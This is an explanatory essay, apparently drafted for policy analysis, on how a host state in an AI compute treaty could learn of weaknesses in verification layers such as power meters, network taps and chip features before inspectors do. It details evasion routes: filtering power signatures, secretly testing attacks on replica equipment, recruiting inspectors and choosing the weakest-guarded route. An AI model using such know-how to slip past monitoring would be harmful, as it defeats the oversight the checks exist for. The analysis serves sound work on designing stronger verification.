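# The Inspected State's Knowledge of Weaknesses in Its Own Verification Layers

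## Layered verification and what each side can know

Layered verification means checking compliance with an agreement by several separate methods, so that one method may detect a violation that another misses. Many proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence depend on it. Such an agreement might cap the computing power a state may use to train new AI models, or require safety tests before a powerful model is widely used. Inspectors would combine evidence from features inside the computer chips, devices on network cables, power meters and the staff who run the machines.

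The *inspector* is a state or international body that checks the facilities of the *host state*. Technical papers usually call the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier." Because the host owns the buildings and runs the machines, it may find out before the inspector does that one of the inspector's methods works badly there.

A power meter is a simple example. Training a large model makes thousands of chips work and pause together about once a second, and a data centre's electricity use rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a building's supply and a program that searches its readings for this rhythm. In five-minute observations, the program detected at least 96% of training runs whose operator was not trying to hide. Detection fell to roughly half when the equipment between the chips and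 the meter filtered out nearly all of the rhythm. The host controls that equipment, while an outsider cannot easily look up which buildings filter out the rhythm, because facility-wide power measurements are proprietary.

Suppose the inspector believes that one building in ten filters the signal. It then estimates the meter's detection rate as 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 91%. This is an average, and the rate in any given building is either 96% or 50%. A host that has measured its own power supply knows which rate applies to its building.

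These percentages are *detection probabilities*, the chance that a given violation raises an alarm. The *miss probability* is one minus the detection probability, so it is 4% in an ordinary building and 50% in a filtering one. A *false alarm* is an alarm when the host has done nothing wrong, and the simulated meter's settings allowed false alarms in 1% of observations. The 91% is an *averaged estimate*, meaning that it averages over what the inspector does not know.

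Published accuracy figures for sensors are averages too. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, distinguished training from other work on a single chip with 97% accuracy across seventeen language models and twenty-five other programs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, summarises earlier results in which performance fell well below the average under particular conditions. One classifier that averaged 98% accuracy detected only 43% of training under a disguise it had not encountered before. Another averaged 97% but fell to between 48% and 88%, until a second test brought it back to at least 98%.

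### The six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed proposal for layering such methods. It covers large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced AI chips running for several months. Hosts would declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for, and the inspector would check the declarations.

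Baker and colleagues split this task into four subgoals, and a regime is only as strong as the weakest of them. For declared computing, the inspector must confirm that the host did the work it declared (subgoal 1.A) and that this work obeys the rules (1.B). For undeclared computing, the inspector must rule out both secret work on declared chips (2.A) and the existence of hidden chips (2.B).

They define a *verification layer* as a set of similar mechanisms, one for each subgoal, and identify six such layers. A complete layer could therefore verify compliance by itself, and further layers add redundancy.

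| Layer | Source of the evidence | Main difficulty, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep signed records of their own work | Severe hardware-security problems; the inspector may not trust the chips' makers |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy some of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
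| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate total computing; trusted chips re-run samples of the declared work | Limited precision and unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations on purpose | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay |
| Interviews | Staff give violations away, for instance by contradicting each other | Accomplices may lie well |
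| National intelligence | Agencies gather human, signals and cyber intelligence | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". They also write that "many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested", and they expect that a determined state could get round the chip-based, network and sensor layers until research advances. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had similarly judged, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that most of the approaches they surveyed needed years of development. By contrast, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, although the most demanding audits, with continuous monitoring for active deception, are not yet feasible.

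Work since 2025 has started to fill in the missing parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for a gateway device that would serve subgoals 1.A and 2.A through network taps. Kimpson tested a current sensor on a real chip, and it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. The test covered only one chip and a small model. Nobody has measured a detection probability for any of the six layers in a working treaty regime, so the layer figures in the examples below are illustrative.

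### Combining the layers

The usual argument for layers is arithmetical. Write d₁, d₂ and so on for the detection probabilities of the layers that a violation has to pass. If the layers fail independently, the whole regime misses the violation with a probability equal to the product of the separate miss probabilities, a rule that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states for defences against attacks on AI systems. The detection probability of the regime is therefore

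D = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ).

If three layers detect a violation with probabilities of 80%, 70% and 50%, their miss probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. These multiply to 0.03, so the regime's overall detection probability, D, is 97%, compared with 80% for the best single layer.

The layers are independent if learning that one missed the violation does not change the chance that the others miss it. Separate equipment does not guarantee independence. In the worst case for the inspector, the 80% layer fails only when the other two also fail, and D is 80%, no better than the best layer alone. In the best case, the three never all fail together, and D is 100%. The individual figures are the same in all three calculations, so the inspector cannot tell from them which result applies.

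Multiplying miss rates can badly underestimate the chance of evasion, even for repeated readings from a single meter. Kimpson and colleagues found a training schedule that hid the activity in up to 73% of five-minute observations. If misses were independent, practically no run would escape notice through all 288 observations in a day, but in the simulation 13% did. The whole-day test used a stricter limit on false alarms, which explains some of the gap. The larger reason is that each run kept the same rhythm throughout, and at some rhythms the meter missed nearly every observation, so a run missed once was more likely to be missed again.

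The six layers are not fully independent, which may be why Baker and colleagues call them only "largely" so. Both the network-tap layer and the sensor layer need small, mutually secured groups of chips to analyse their data, and a flaw in those chips could weaken both layers. Chips that block forbidden work would help against hidden data centres only after someone had found the factories and perhaps the older chips, probably by non-technical means. Some connections help the inspector. Tampering with chips or sensors takes people, who Baker and colleagues point out are potential whistleblowers, so the personnel layers make the technical ones less likely to fail. Layers can also fail together because the host chooses a violation that exploits weaknesses in several of them.

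### When cheating pays

How high D has to be depends on what the host stands to win and lose. Game theorists have studied this question since the early 1960s using *inspection games*. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines these as models in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is following rules that it may have an interest in breaking.

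Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the simplest version for arms control. A host that complies gets nothing extra. One that cheats gains G if the inspector misses the violation and loses L if the inspector detects it. Its expected return from cheating is

(1 − D)G − DL,

which is positive only when D is below G/(G + L). That ratio is the *deterrence threshold*. If the penalty is four times the gain, a detection probability above 20% is enough to deter. If the gain is three times the penalty, the inspector needs more than 75%. A state that expects a decisive military advantage from secret training would face a threshold higher still.

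False alarms raise the threshold because they make honesty less rewarding. Let F be an honest host's loss from a false alarm and α the probability of one. The threshold becomes (G + αF)/(G + L). With G = 3, L = 1, F = 0.5 and a 10% false-alarm rate, it rises from 75% to about 76%. Avenhaus derives a second effect that matters more than the size of this shift. Because false alarms also harm the inspector, an inspector sure of the host's honesty would rather not check at all, and then the host would cheat. Steady compliance returns only if the inspector always checks and credibly announces its false-alarm rate in advance.

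An alarm must also lead to a penalty. Cankaya observes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a technical mismatch does not show whether it came from cheating, a software fault or a stray bit flip. A host that can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear. If only half of all justified alarms ended in a penalty, the D in the formula would have to be half the technical detection rate.

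### The knowledge advantage

In Avenhaus's model both players use the same D, so although the inspector is uncertain about the host's behaviour, neither side knows more than the other about how well the checks work. That assumption does not hold for the power meter. An *ignorant host*, which knows only the inspector's averages, would put D at 91%, while an *informed host* in a filtering building would put it at 50%.

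Suppose the threshold is 75%, with G = 3 and L = 1, and the meter is the only layer. The ignorant host expects to lose about 0.66 by cheating, so it complies. The informed host in the filtering building expects to gain 1 by cheating. The inspector's average detection probability is correct for the whole population of buildings and well above the threshold, but it does not deter the host for which deterrence matters most. A host's *knowledge advantage* is what it knows about its own detection probability that the inspector's average leaves out.

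Uncertainty that both sides share creates no such advantage. In Kimpson's experiments, the current sensor compared a chip's activity with earlier recordings of permitted work, and it failed in two ways. In a loud failure, the alarm sounded almost constantly during permitted work, so anyone could tell that something was wrong. In a silent failure, the monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on permitted work either, so its normal operation gave the inspector no sign of a problem. An honest mistake in setting up the recordings was enough to cause a silent failure. After such a mistake, neither side knows that the monitor is useless, and an average over good and bad monitors describes what both can expect from it. If the host caused the fault on purpose or discovers it later, the same defect becomes the host's private information. Later sections cover how a host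 might discover such a fault.

A host may know about a weakness and still be unable to exploit it. Cankaya grants that a host could build replicas of the inspector's equipment, test attacks on them in secret and use only the attacks that proved reliable. It would still have to get past every layer at once, on every attempt, since the inspector needs to catch it only once. Exploiting a weakness can also take much more computing. The two scheduling methods that hid training from the simulated meter in more than half of the observations needed 93% and 267% more computing to reach the same result in small-scale tests.

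Many hosts with this knowledge will not want to cheat. Kimpson and colleagues note that an operator may install equipment that smooths a data centre's power use solely to protect the electricity grid. Officials have often objected that game theorists treat states which have ratified a treaty as likely cheats. Avenhaus replies that they do so for methodological reasons, because showing that a state does best by complying requires working out what it would get by deviating.

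The host may also be unsure what the inspector knows. Kimpson and colleagues assumed in their simulations that the operator knew the detection program, its settings, the alarm threshold and everything else except the meter's random noise. That is a sensible worst case for testing a meter. A real host would know less, particularly about intelligence agencies, which do not publish their findings. Suppose the host knows that its building filters the signal, but the inspector has secretly learned this too and added a second meter closer to the chips. The host would then plan for a 50% detection rate when the actual rate might be 96%.

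## How a host state learns of a weak layer first

Because the host runs the site, it will usually be the first to learn of a weakness that exists only there, such as power equipment that hides the rhythm of training from a meter. Either side may be first to find a design flaw, such as a mistake in a device's circuits, because the flaw exists in every copy and both sides can study copies. The inspector has an advantage in finding design flaws because it gathers results from many sites and may notice that one kind of device behaves oddly at all of them.

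### Custody of the equipment

Verification equipment stays in the host's building after the inspectors leave. In Cankaya's proposed system, network taps turn the data going in and out of groups of AI servers into *hashes*, short codes that change whenever the data change but do not reveal them. The inspector receives only the hashes. The host keeps the data and must later produce, in a secured environment on its own premises, any samples the inspector asks for.

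This arrangement protects trade secrets and customers' information, but it leaves the inspector knowing less than the host. The host knows both what its machines sent and what the tap recorded, so it can spot anything the tap missed. The inspector has only the tap's record, in coded form, and cannot tell whether anything is missing from it.

The host also has a legitimate reason to study the equipment closely. Cankaya assumes that the inspector may be a rival state hoping to steal the host's AI models, code and training data, so both sides may examine the optical parts that control where data can flow. If a thorough examination would destroy a part, Cankaya suggests making that part easy to swap out and send to a laboratory. The host's checks for spying will also teach it how the equipment works.

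Guards and cameras limit what a host can do with this access. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of everyone who enters a data centre and of the devices they touch. He doubts that hardware alone will soon fully protect against tampering by a highly capable state. Academic researchers with physical access to a machine have repeatedly defeated the protections of commercial trusted hardware. A guard can stop a technician from opening a device, but the host will still know when the device restarted, overheated or lost power.

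### Buildings and maintenance

A data centre's operator has the wiring plans, the repair logs and years of readings from its own instruments, while the inspector has the documents the host hands over and any measurements taken during inspection visits. The inspector may not know that engineers moved a row of servers last month, or that a new battery system is now connected between the chips and the meter.

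The inspector's knowledge also goes out of date. Suppose that each year 5% of the buildings that don't yet filter the meter's signal start doing so by installing new equipment. After three years, the share of filtering buildings has risen from 10% to about 23%, and the meter's true average detection probability has fallen from 91% to about 85%. An inspector that surveyed the buildings only once still assumes 91%. The operator of a newly altered building knows about the change the day its engineers finish, and would need only a short series of measurements to learn that the detection probability there is now 50%.

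A host can also learn of weaknesses before the inspectors arrive, because whoever built the hall knows what lies behind its walls and under its floors. Cankaya lists the construction process among the stages that a host might attack, alongside the supply chain and the installed hardware, but leaves the details of a secure set-up for later work. The problem is worst in existing data centres, because their owners finished them before anyone agreed on a treaty.

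### Watching the inspectors at work

A host sees every request an inspector makes. In Cankaya's system it has to supply the records behind each one, so over the years it accumulates a complete list of what the inspector chose to check. The host can't use this list to predict the next request if the choices are truly random, but it can find the pattern if the inspector favours certain machines or times of day.

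The host state can also find a pattern that is not there. Suppose an inspector makes twenty visits, each to one of ten rooms chosen at random. The chance that the inspector never enters a particular room is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so on average 1.2 of the ten rooms go unvisited. The host could mistake such a room for a blind spot.

The host's knowledge of what there was to find is much more valuable than the list of requests. When a layer raises no alarm, the host can tell whether it complied or the layer missed a violation, but the inspector cannot. The host may even discover a miss by accident. For example, a technician might start an undeclared training run by mistake, and the host might find it in its own logs a week later. If no inspector ever asks about the run, the host has evidence that the meter missed it, while the inspector has recorded nothing unusual.

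The power meter shows how much a single accident of this kind could teach. Take an ignorant host, which begins with the inspector's belief that its building has a 10% chance of filtering the signal. For simplicity, treat each run as one opportunity for detection, with the same miss probabilities as before (50% if the building filters, 4% if not). After one unnoticed run, the probability that the building filters the signal is

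(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 58%.

| Runs that went unnoticed | Host's belief that its building filters the signal | Host's estimate of the detection probability | Inspector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 91% | 91% |
| One | 58% | 69% | 91% |
| Two | 95% | 53% | 91% |

With a deterrence threshold of 75%, the first mistake is enough to make cheating look worthwhile. A host that reported the mistake would give the inspector the same information and lose its advantage. Whether hosts report mistakes depends on how the inspector responds. A host that expects punishment for an honest error has a reason to stay silent even if it never intends to cheat.

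The host also learns from investigations of false alarms. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and their causes, and to agree in advance on a procedure for investigating the rest. Without one, accusations over software faults could cause the agreement to collapse. But a host that takes part in these investigations learns which anomalies the inspectors accept as malfunctions and how far they pursue the others.

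The most direct way to learn what inspectors know is to recruit one of them. An employee of the inspectorate could pass on alarm thresholds, visit schedules or a list of known defects. A careful inspector will already have allowed for the listed defects in its estimates, so the list is useful to the host mainly for working out which defects the inspector has not found. If the host has discovered a weakness that is not on the list, it no longer needs to fear that the inspector has secretly installed a second meter to cover it.

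States collect intelligence about AI. According to the Romanian news report *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026), China's spy agency has been running a secret campaign to obtain information about AI and to help Chinese companies get advanced chips. An inspectorate that held details of every large data centre in the world would be an obvious target for any state with a capable intelligence service. Among past host states, Iraq learned a good deal from its dealings with nuclear inspectors, whereas North Korea misjudged what inspectors could measure.

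### Secret trials on replicas

Accidents are rare, and a host that deliberately tested the installed equipment would risk setting off a real alarm. Cankaya's concession that a host could secretly test its methods on replicas is therefore important. A failed trial on a replica sets off an alarm only in the host's own laboratory, so the host loses time and money but faces no penalty.

A host might not need many trials. Suppose the threshold is again 75%. If a method's detection probability were 75% or more, three independent trials would all go unnoticed at most 1.6% of the time (0.25³), so three trials without an alarm are good evidence that the method falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 20%, where the penalty is four times the gain, the host would need fourteen trials to bring the chance of being misled below 5%. To be equally sure that detection is below 1%, it would need about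 300. Heavy penalties therefore deter a host directly and also increase the testing it needs before it can be confident that detection falls below the threshold.

A host that tries many methods will be misled more often than these figures suggest. If it tested a hundred methods that each had a 75% chance of detection in each trial, one or two would probably pass three trials by luck and look just like methods that work. Retesting the methods that passed solves the problem, but it takes longer, and a large secret testing programme gives whistleblowers more to report.

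The harder question for the host is whether its replica matches the real system. It can copy the devices in its own buildings fairly closely, but it can't so easily copy the software the inspector runs elsewhere, the inspector's secret settings or another country's intelligence service. Suppose 300 clean trials have convinced a host that a method has a 1% chance of detection on the replica, but the host sees a 20% chance that the real system differs in some way that would restore detection to 96%. Its overall estimate is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 96%, or about 20%. That is low enough to tempt a host whose threshold is 75%. If the threshold is 20%, doubt about the replica offsets roughly everything the host gained from the trials.

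Later analysis adds to the host's doubt. Under Cankaya's proposal, the inspector can re-examine old records with new software, so the host would have to guess what future programs will detect as well as what current ones miss. The host also cannot switch off the monitoring equipment, because missing hashes would alert the inspector. The equipment would have to keep producing plausible records that pass later checks. The host can use a replica to practise against the current software, but its trial results become less useful whenever the inspector changes something.

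Cankaya also points out that a host would need a flaw that open testing by friendly attackers, known as *red-teaming*, had missed. How reassuring this is depends on how likely two separate searches are to find the same flaw, which software researchers have studied for more than twenty years.

### What the suppliers of chips know

The company that designed a host's chips sometimes knows more about them than the host does. The host can watch how the chips behave, but the designer has the plans, the test results and a list of unpublished defects. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that only a few factories can make them, and gives TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China as examples. In most countries with AI data centres, the host therefore relies on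 a foreign designer, a foreign factory or both.

| Chips in the host's data centres | What the host is likely to know | What the inspecting state may know |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by the host's own companies | Design, unpublished defects and behaviour on site | What the host discloses and what laboratory tests reveal |
| Designed by the inspecting state's companies | Behaviour on site | Design and unpublished defects, if the companies share them |
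| Designed in a third state | Behaviour on site | What the third state chooses to share |

Within the same data centre, China could have both custody of Huawei's chips and their maker's knowledge of them, but only custody of Nvidia's. An American inspector might then know of a flaw in the Nvidia chips' security features that the Chinese operators had not noticed, which would reverse the host's usual advantage. The United States as a host would have Nvidia's knowledge as well as custody, at least if the company shared what it knew. A country that only rents out buildings full of imported chips would have custody alone.

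Neither hosts nor inspectors can be sure that such knowledge is complete. According to Cankaya, researchers have shown that a factory could make a malicious change to a chip that would be nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya expects neither side would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments", and therefore proposes that each side rely on its own processors and compare the results.

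Under that proposal, the flaws that matter for detection are in the inspector's processors, which the inspector's own industry designed. The host still has the processors in its building, but it would have to discover their flaws from outside, as any other attacker would, instead of reading about them in its own companies' files.

In an agreement between two large powers, each is both host and inspector, and both sides often use the same type of device. A state that finds a flaw in the shared design can keep quiet and exploit it at home, but its own inspectors will then go on relying on a device that the other side may also have learned to defeat. If it reports the flaw, both sides lose the chance to exploit it. A state that fears its rival's cheating more than it values its own chance to cheat will do better by reporting. It has no such incentive to report a weakness in the wiring of one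 of its own buildings, because the rival cannot use that weakness.

### How much computing is undeclared

Hidden chips are the clearest example of a quantity that one side might simply count while the other has to estimate it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a proposal for an AI agreement between the United States and China. Plan A relies on tracing existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the proposal's text, reports that the project expects to trace 98.5% of them. The remaining 1.5% might be in secret facilities.

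The project's supplement on covert projects gives a range instead. A passage in the discussion below *Plan A*, the project's note on further research, considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the agreement. It estimates with 80% confidence that the effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 1.5% figure is just above the top of that range, so it is a cautious reading of it.

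The scenario assumes that the world will have computing power equal to about 200 million Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2029. If the agreement began then, the range would run from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A reader gives the supplement's median as 1.5 million, which, according to a reply, is before accounting for detection. According to the project's note, its team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and substantial uncertainty remains.

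These figures describe what a host could hide under certain assumptions, including competent enforcement by the United States, not what any state has hidden. A host would know whether it had started such an effort, while the inspector would have to consider both possibilities.

The width of the range matters because computing power determines how quickly a secret project could advance. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about six times slower. Its 80% range is 3.5 to 8 times. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a state hiding 1.5% of its computing power would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If the same sixfold slowdown applied at that scale, a secret project with a tenth as much computing power would need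 about sixty years. Only the host would know which project it was running, so the inspector would have to plan for the faster one.

Present-day chip smuggling shows how hard it is to narrow such a range from outside. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the country's computing power. Indictments and investigative reports account for nearly 300,000, barely more than the bottom of the range. The rest of the estimate is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

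Tracing individual shipments gives stronger evidence, but it covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, identified fifty shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. By comparison, Megaspeed International, a Singaporean company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and C4ADS could say only that its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

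The supplier's knowledge therefore becomes less useful with every resale. Nvidia knows what it sold and to whom, but its customer records identify the first buyer, not necessarily the building where the chips now run. In June 2026 FDD (2026), a policy institute in Washington, noted that Chinese companies had also been able to buy chips through subsidiaries in other countries, and that it was unclear how many chips they had bought. New guidance from the US Commerce Department did not require chip producers to check whether their orders were going to such subsidiaries.

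Nuclear inspectors have had to work with similar ranges. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) gives only a very rough estimate of the largest undeclared stockpile that might escape detection.

The host state does not always know the exact number of diverted chips. A government that organised the diversion itself could count them, but private companies that smuggled them in for profit might hide them from their own government as well, especially once it had signed a treaty that required it to declare them. A government that wanted to comply could then submit a false declaration without knowing it. The campaign Ilie reports suggests that at least some acquisitions have had official help, but it does not show that anyone in Beijing keeps a complete list.

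### Who finds a flaw first

For flaws in a shared design, custody matters less than the time each side spends searching. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives an example of how little a larger search may help the defender. In its example, a program contains a million flaws, and a tester would take a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Because there are so many flaws, an attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one a year.

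If the defender tests for 100 million hours, about a year's work for 50,000 full-time staff and 100,000 times as long as the attacker, it finds roughly 100,000 flaws. That is only a tenth of the total, so the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is only about 10%.

A verification device should be much simpler than a large commercial program, so it should have fewer flaws that only the host state knows about. If it contained ten flaws, each equally hard to find, the lone attacker would find one about every 100,000 years. But a host state that spent 100 million hours of its own searching would find about one in a year, and an inspector that searched just as hard would have only a 10% chance of knowing about that flaw.

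Some real flaws are harder to find than others, and researchers often look in the same places. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure what happens in practice. Both concern *zero-days* (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them) or ordinary flaws that might have become zero-days.

In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-days and their exploits, most of which came from a private research group. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical stockpile, only about 5.7% of the flaws became public within a year because someone else discovered them. The median time to write a working exploit was 22 days.

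In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated a much higher figure. They examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including web browsers and the Android operating system, and estimated that 15% to 20% are rediscovered at least once within a year. The difference probably comes largely from the samples. A group that lives by exploiting secret flaws tends to keep those that others are unlikely to find. Records of reported flaws come from popular programs that many people search at the same time, and they leave out unreported flaws.

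Neither sample resembles a network tap that only a few hundred specialists have handled. With fewer people searching, rediscovery might be slower than in either study, although open red-teaming would add searchers. Even at the higher rate of 20% a year, four flaws in five would still be secret after twelve months. That would leave a host plenty of time, since the secret training that an AI agreement is meant to prevent might take only several months.

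These measurements also predate AI systems that can search for flaws. Such systems give each side many more hours of testing for the same money, and Anderson's arithmetic shows why the effect is hard to predict. The table uses the earlier example of a large program with a million flaws. The host starts with 1,000 hours of testing and the inspector with 100 million, and AI multiplies both by the same factor. The table assumes that the two searches are independent and that the inspector repairs every flaw it finds.

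| Increase in both sides' testing | Flaws the host finds in a year | Chance that the inspector has found any given one | Flaws known only to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 times | 10 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 30 times | 30 | 95% | 1.5 |
| 100 times | 100 | over 99.9% | less than 0.01 |

An equal, moderate increase in both sides' ability to find flaws makes the inspector's position worse, because the host finds more flaws than the inspector can catch up with. That position improves only with a much larger increase, which lets the inspector find nearly all the flaws and leaves the host with hardly any secrets. The improvement would come sooner if both sides used similar AI models, because they would tend to find the same flaws. New versions of the device would delay it by adding new flaws.

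However, equal access to the best AI is far from certain. If only the host's testing grew tenfold, the host would know of about nine secret flaws instead of one. If only the inspector's testing grew tenfold, the inspector would have a 63% chance of also finding the host's one flaw. The America First Policy Institute argues that the world's best AI capabilities are in undisclosed models that only AI companies' staff can use. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued policies to keep powerful cyber capabilities away from adversaries and give the US government access to them, but the institute sees the undisclosed models as a loophole. A state where such a company is located could get access to the company's best model before an international inspectorate did.

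China might follow a similar course. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a Chinese developer building a model comparable to Mythos, a powerful system from the American company Anthropic. The developer might release it with little interference, or offer it first to ministries, then to trusted companies and only later, in a limited form, to consumers. The model might also stay inside laboratories and ministries, with outsiders hearing only rumours. These scenarios are speculation by the newsletter's staff, but they would affect verification differently. An open release would let inspectors search for weaknesses with the same tool as the host. If the model were confined to ministries, the host could search alone, and the inspector might not even know that the search had begun.

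## Choosing the route guarded by the weakest layer

The simplest way for a host to use its knowledge of weak layers is to choose where to cheat. A state that wanted to train a forbidden model could run the training in a declared data centre and describe it as something else. It could also leave the run out of its declaration, or use chips the inspector does not know about. Each of these *routes* has its own checks. For example, a power meter in a declared building cannot detect a training run in a secret one.

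To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose for now that every route has to pass only one layer.

### The expected minimum

Suppose there are three routes, each guarded by one layer. The inspector believes that each layer has a two-thirds chance of being *sound*, in which case it detects 90% of violations, and a one-third chance of being *broken*, in which case it detects none. The inspector's average estimate for each layer is therefore 2/3 × 90%, or 60%. A host that doesn't know which layers, if any, are broken has no reason to prefer one route, and its chance of detection is 60% whichever it picks.

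An informed host chooses a route guarded by a broken layer if there is one. It faces a sound layer only if all three are sound, which happens with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%. The regime therefore catches it with probability 8/27 × 0.9, or about 26.7%.

| Broken layers | Probability | Detection probability for an ignorant host | Detection probability for an informed host |
|---|---|---|---|
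| None | 8/27 | 90% | 90% |
| One | 12/27 | 60% | 0% |
| Two | 6/27 | 30% | 0% |
| Three | 1/27 | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all cases | | 60% | 26.7% |

The same reasoning works for any number of routes. An ignorant host takes the route with the lowest average detection probability, so the inspector can expect to catch it with probability min(E[d₁], …, E[dₙ]), where E is the average over everything the inspector does not know. An informed host takes the route with the lowest actual detection probability, so the inspector can expect to catch it with probability E[min(d₁, …, dₙ)], the *expected minimum*.

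The expected minimum is never higher than the smallest average. In every possible case, the lowest detection probability is no higher than the first layer's, so its average cannot be higher than the first layer's average. The same holds for every other layer. The two figures are equal only if one particular layer is always the weakest or tied for weakest. An inspector that reports the smallest average as the strength of its regime is therefore giving the best case for the inspector, in which the host's knowledge does not help it choose a route.

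How far the expected minimum falls below the averages depends on how the flaws are correlated. If the three layers share a design, so that all are sound or all are broken, the informed host gains nothing by choosing among them, and its average chance of being detected is 60%. If exactly one of the three is always broken, the informed host can choose that one, and its chance of being detected is zero. The averaged estimate for each layer is 60% in both cases.

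Each additional route with an independent layer of this kind weakens the inspector's position. The expected minimum is 40% with two routes, about 12% with five and less than 2% with ten, while the averaged estimate for each layer stays at 60%. A host can have many routes because it owns many buildings. In the power-meter example, a host with one building faces a 91% chance of detection on average. With ten buildings, there is a 65% chance that at least one filters the signal, and if the host knows which, its average chance of detection falls to 66%.

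These figures are for a host that always cheats, but a real host can also comply. Suppose it has the three routes and the gain from cheating equals the penalty, so the deterrence threshold is 50%. The ignorant host expects a 60% chance of detection and complies. The informed host complies when all three layers are sound. In the other 70% of cases it cheats without risk. No violation ever sets off an alarm, and the inspector could take the absence of alarms as evidence that its layers deter cheating.

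Heasler, Wood and Reichmuth (2007) draw a similar lesson about border scanners for smuggled nuclear weapons. They conclude in *Game Theoretic Evaluation of Threat Detection Problems* that a proper evaluation has to test the scanners against a competent adversary who chooses how to hide the weapon.

### Limits on the host's choice

A weak route may be too small for what the host wants to do. Bahamondes Pizarro (2024), in *Strategic Resource Coordination for Detecting Illegal Activity*, analyses a smuggler who hides several items in places, each with limited space and its own detection probability. If the inspectors can search every place, the smuggler fills the one with the lowest detection probability, then the next lowest, and so on until everything is hidden.

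Suppose a secret training run needs more chips than any one route can take, so the host has to use two of the three routes, and a single alarm on either exposes the whole project. Even an informed host is safe only if at least two layers are broken, which happens in 7 cases out of 27. Its average chance of detection is about 69%, compared with 84% for a host that picks two routes blindly. Knowledge still helps the host, but much less than when one route was enough. A rule that keeps each possible hiding place small would therefore protect even an inspector that never learned which layers were broken.

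The host also has to know where the weakness will be when it commits the violation. McCann and Dahan (2025), in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, studied inspectors who randomly assign equipment and teams of differing quality to locations. They found that these inspectors gain nothing by concealing how good their equipment is. The three-route example shows why. If exactly one of the three devices is broken and all three stay where they are, a host that knows which one is broken never faces detection. If the inspector secretly shuffles them before each violation could begin, the host faces a 60% chance of detection on every route, even if it knows that one device is useless.

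Shuffling works only for weaknesses in equipment the inspector can move. The inspector can move a faulty meter to another building, but not a power supply that hides the signal from every meter in its building.

### Acquisition path analysis

Nuclear inspectors already take into account that a state can choose its route to a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not use civilian nuclear programmes to make them. Its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the early 1990s led it to look beyond the facilities that states declare. Its methods include *acquisition path analysis*, a search for every plausible sequence of steps a state could take to obtain material for a weapon.

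Listner, Canty and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, set out a mathematical version in three stages. The first is to draw a network. Its points are forms of nuclear material, and the lines between them are the processes that turn one form into another. A process can be one of four kinds:

- diversion of material from an existing facility
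- misuse of an existing facility
- undeclared import
- processing in a secret facility.

If the state has no enrichment plant, the analysts remove the line for misusing one. They always keep the line for secret enrichment, because any state might build a hidden plant.

Experts then grade each process for technical difficulty, time and cost, from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive). The average of the three grades is the length of that line. The analysts also estimate the probability that a given set of inspection measures would miss each process.

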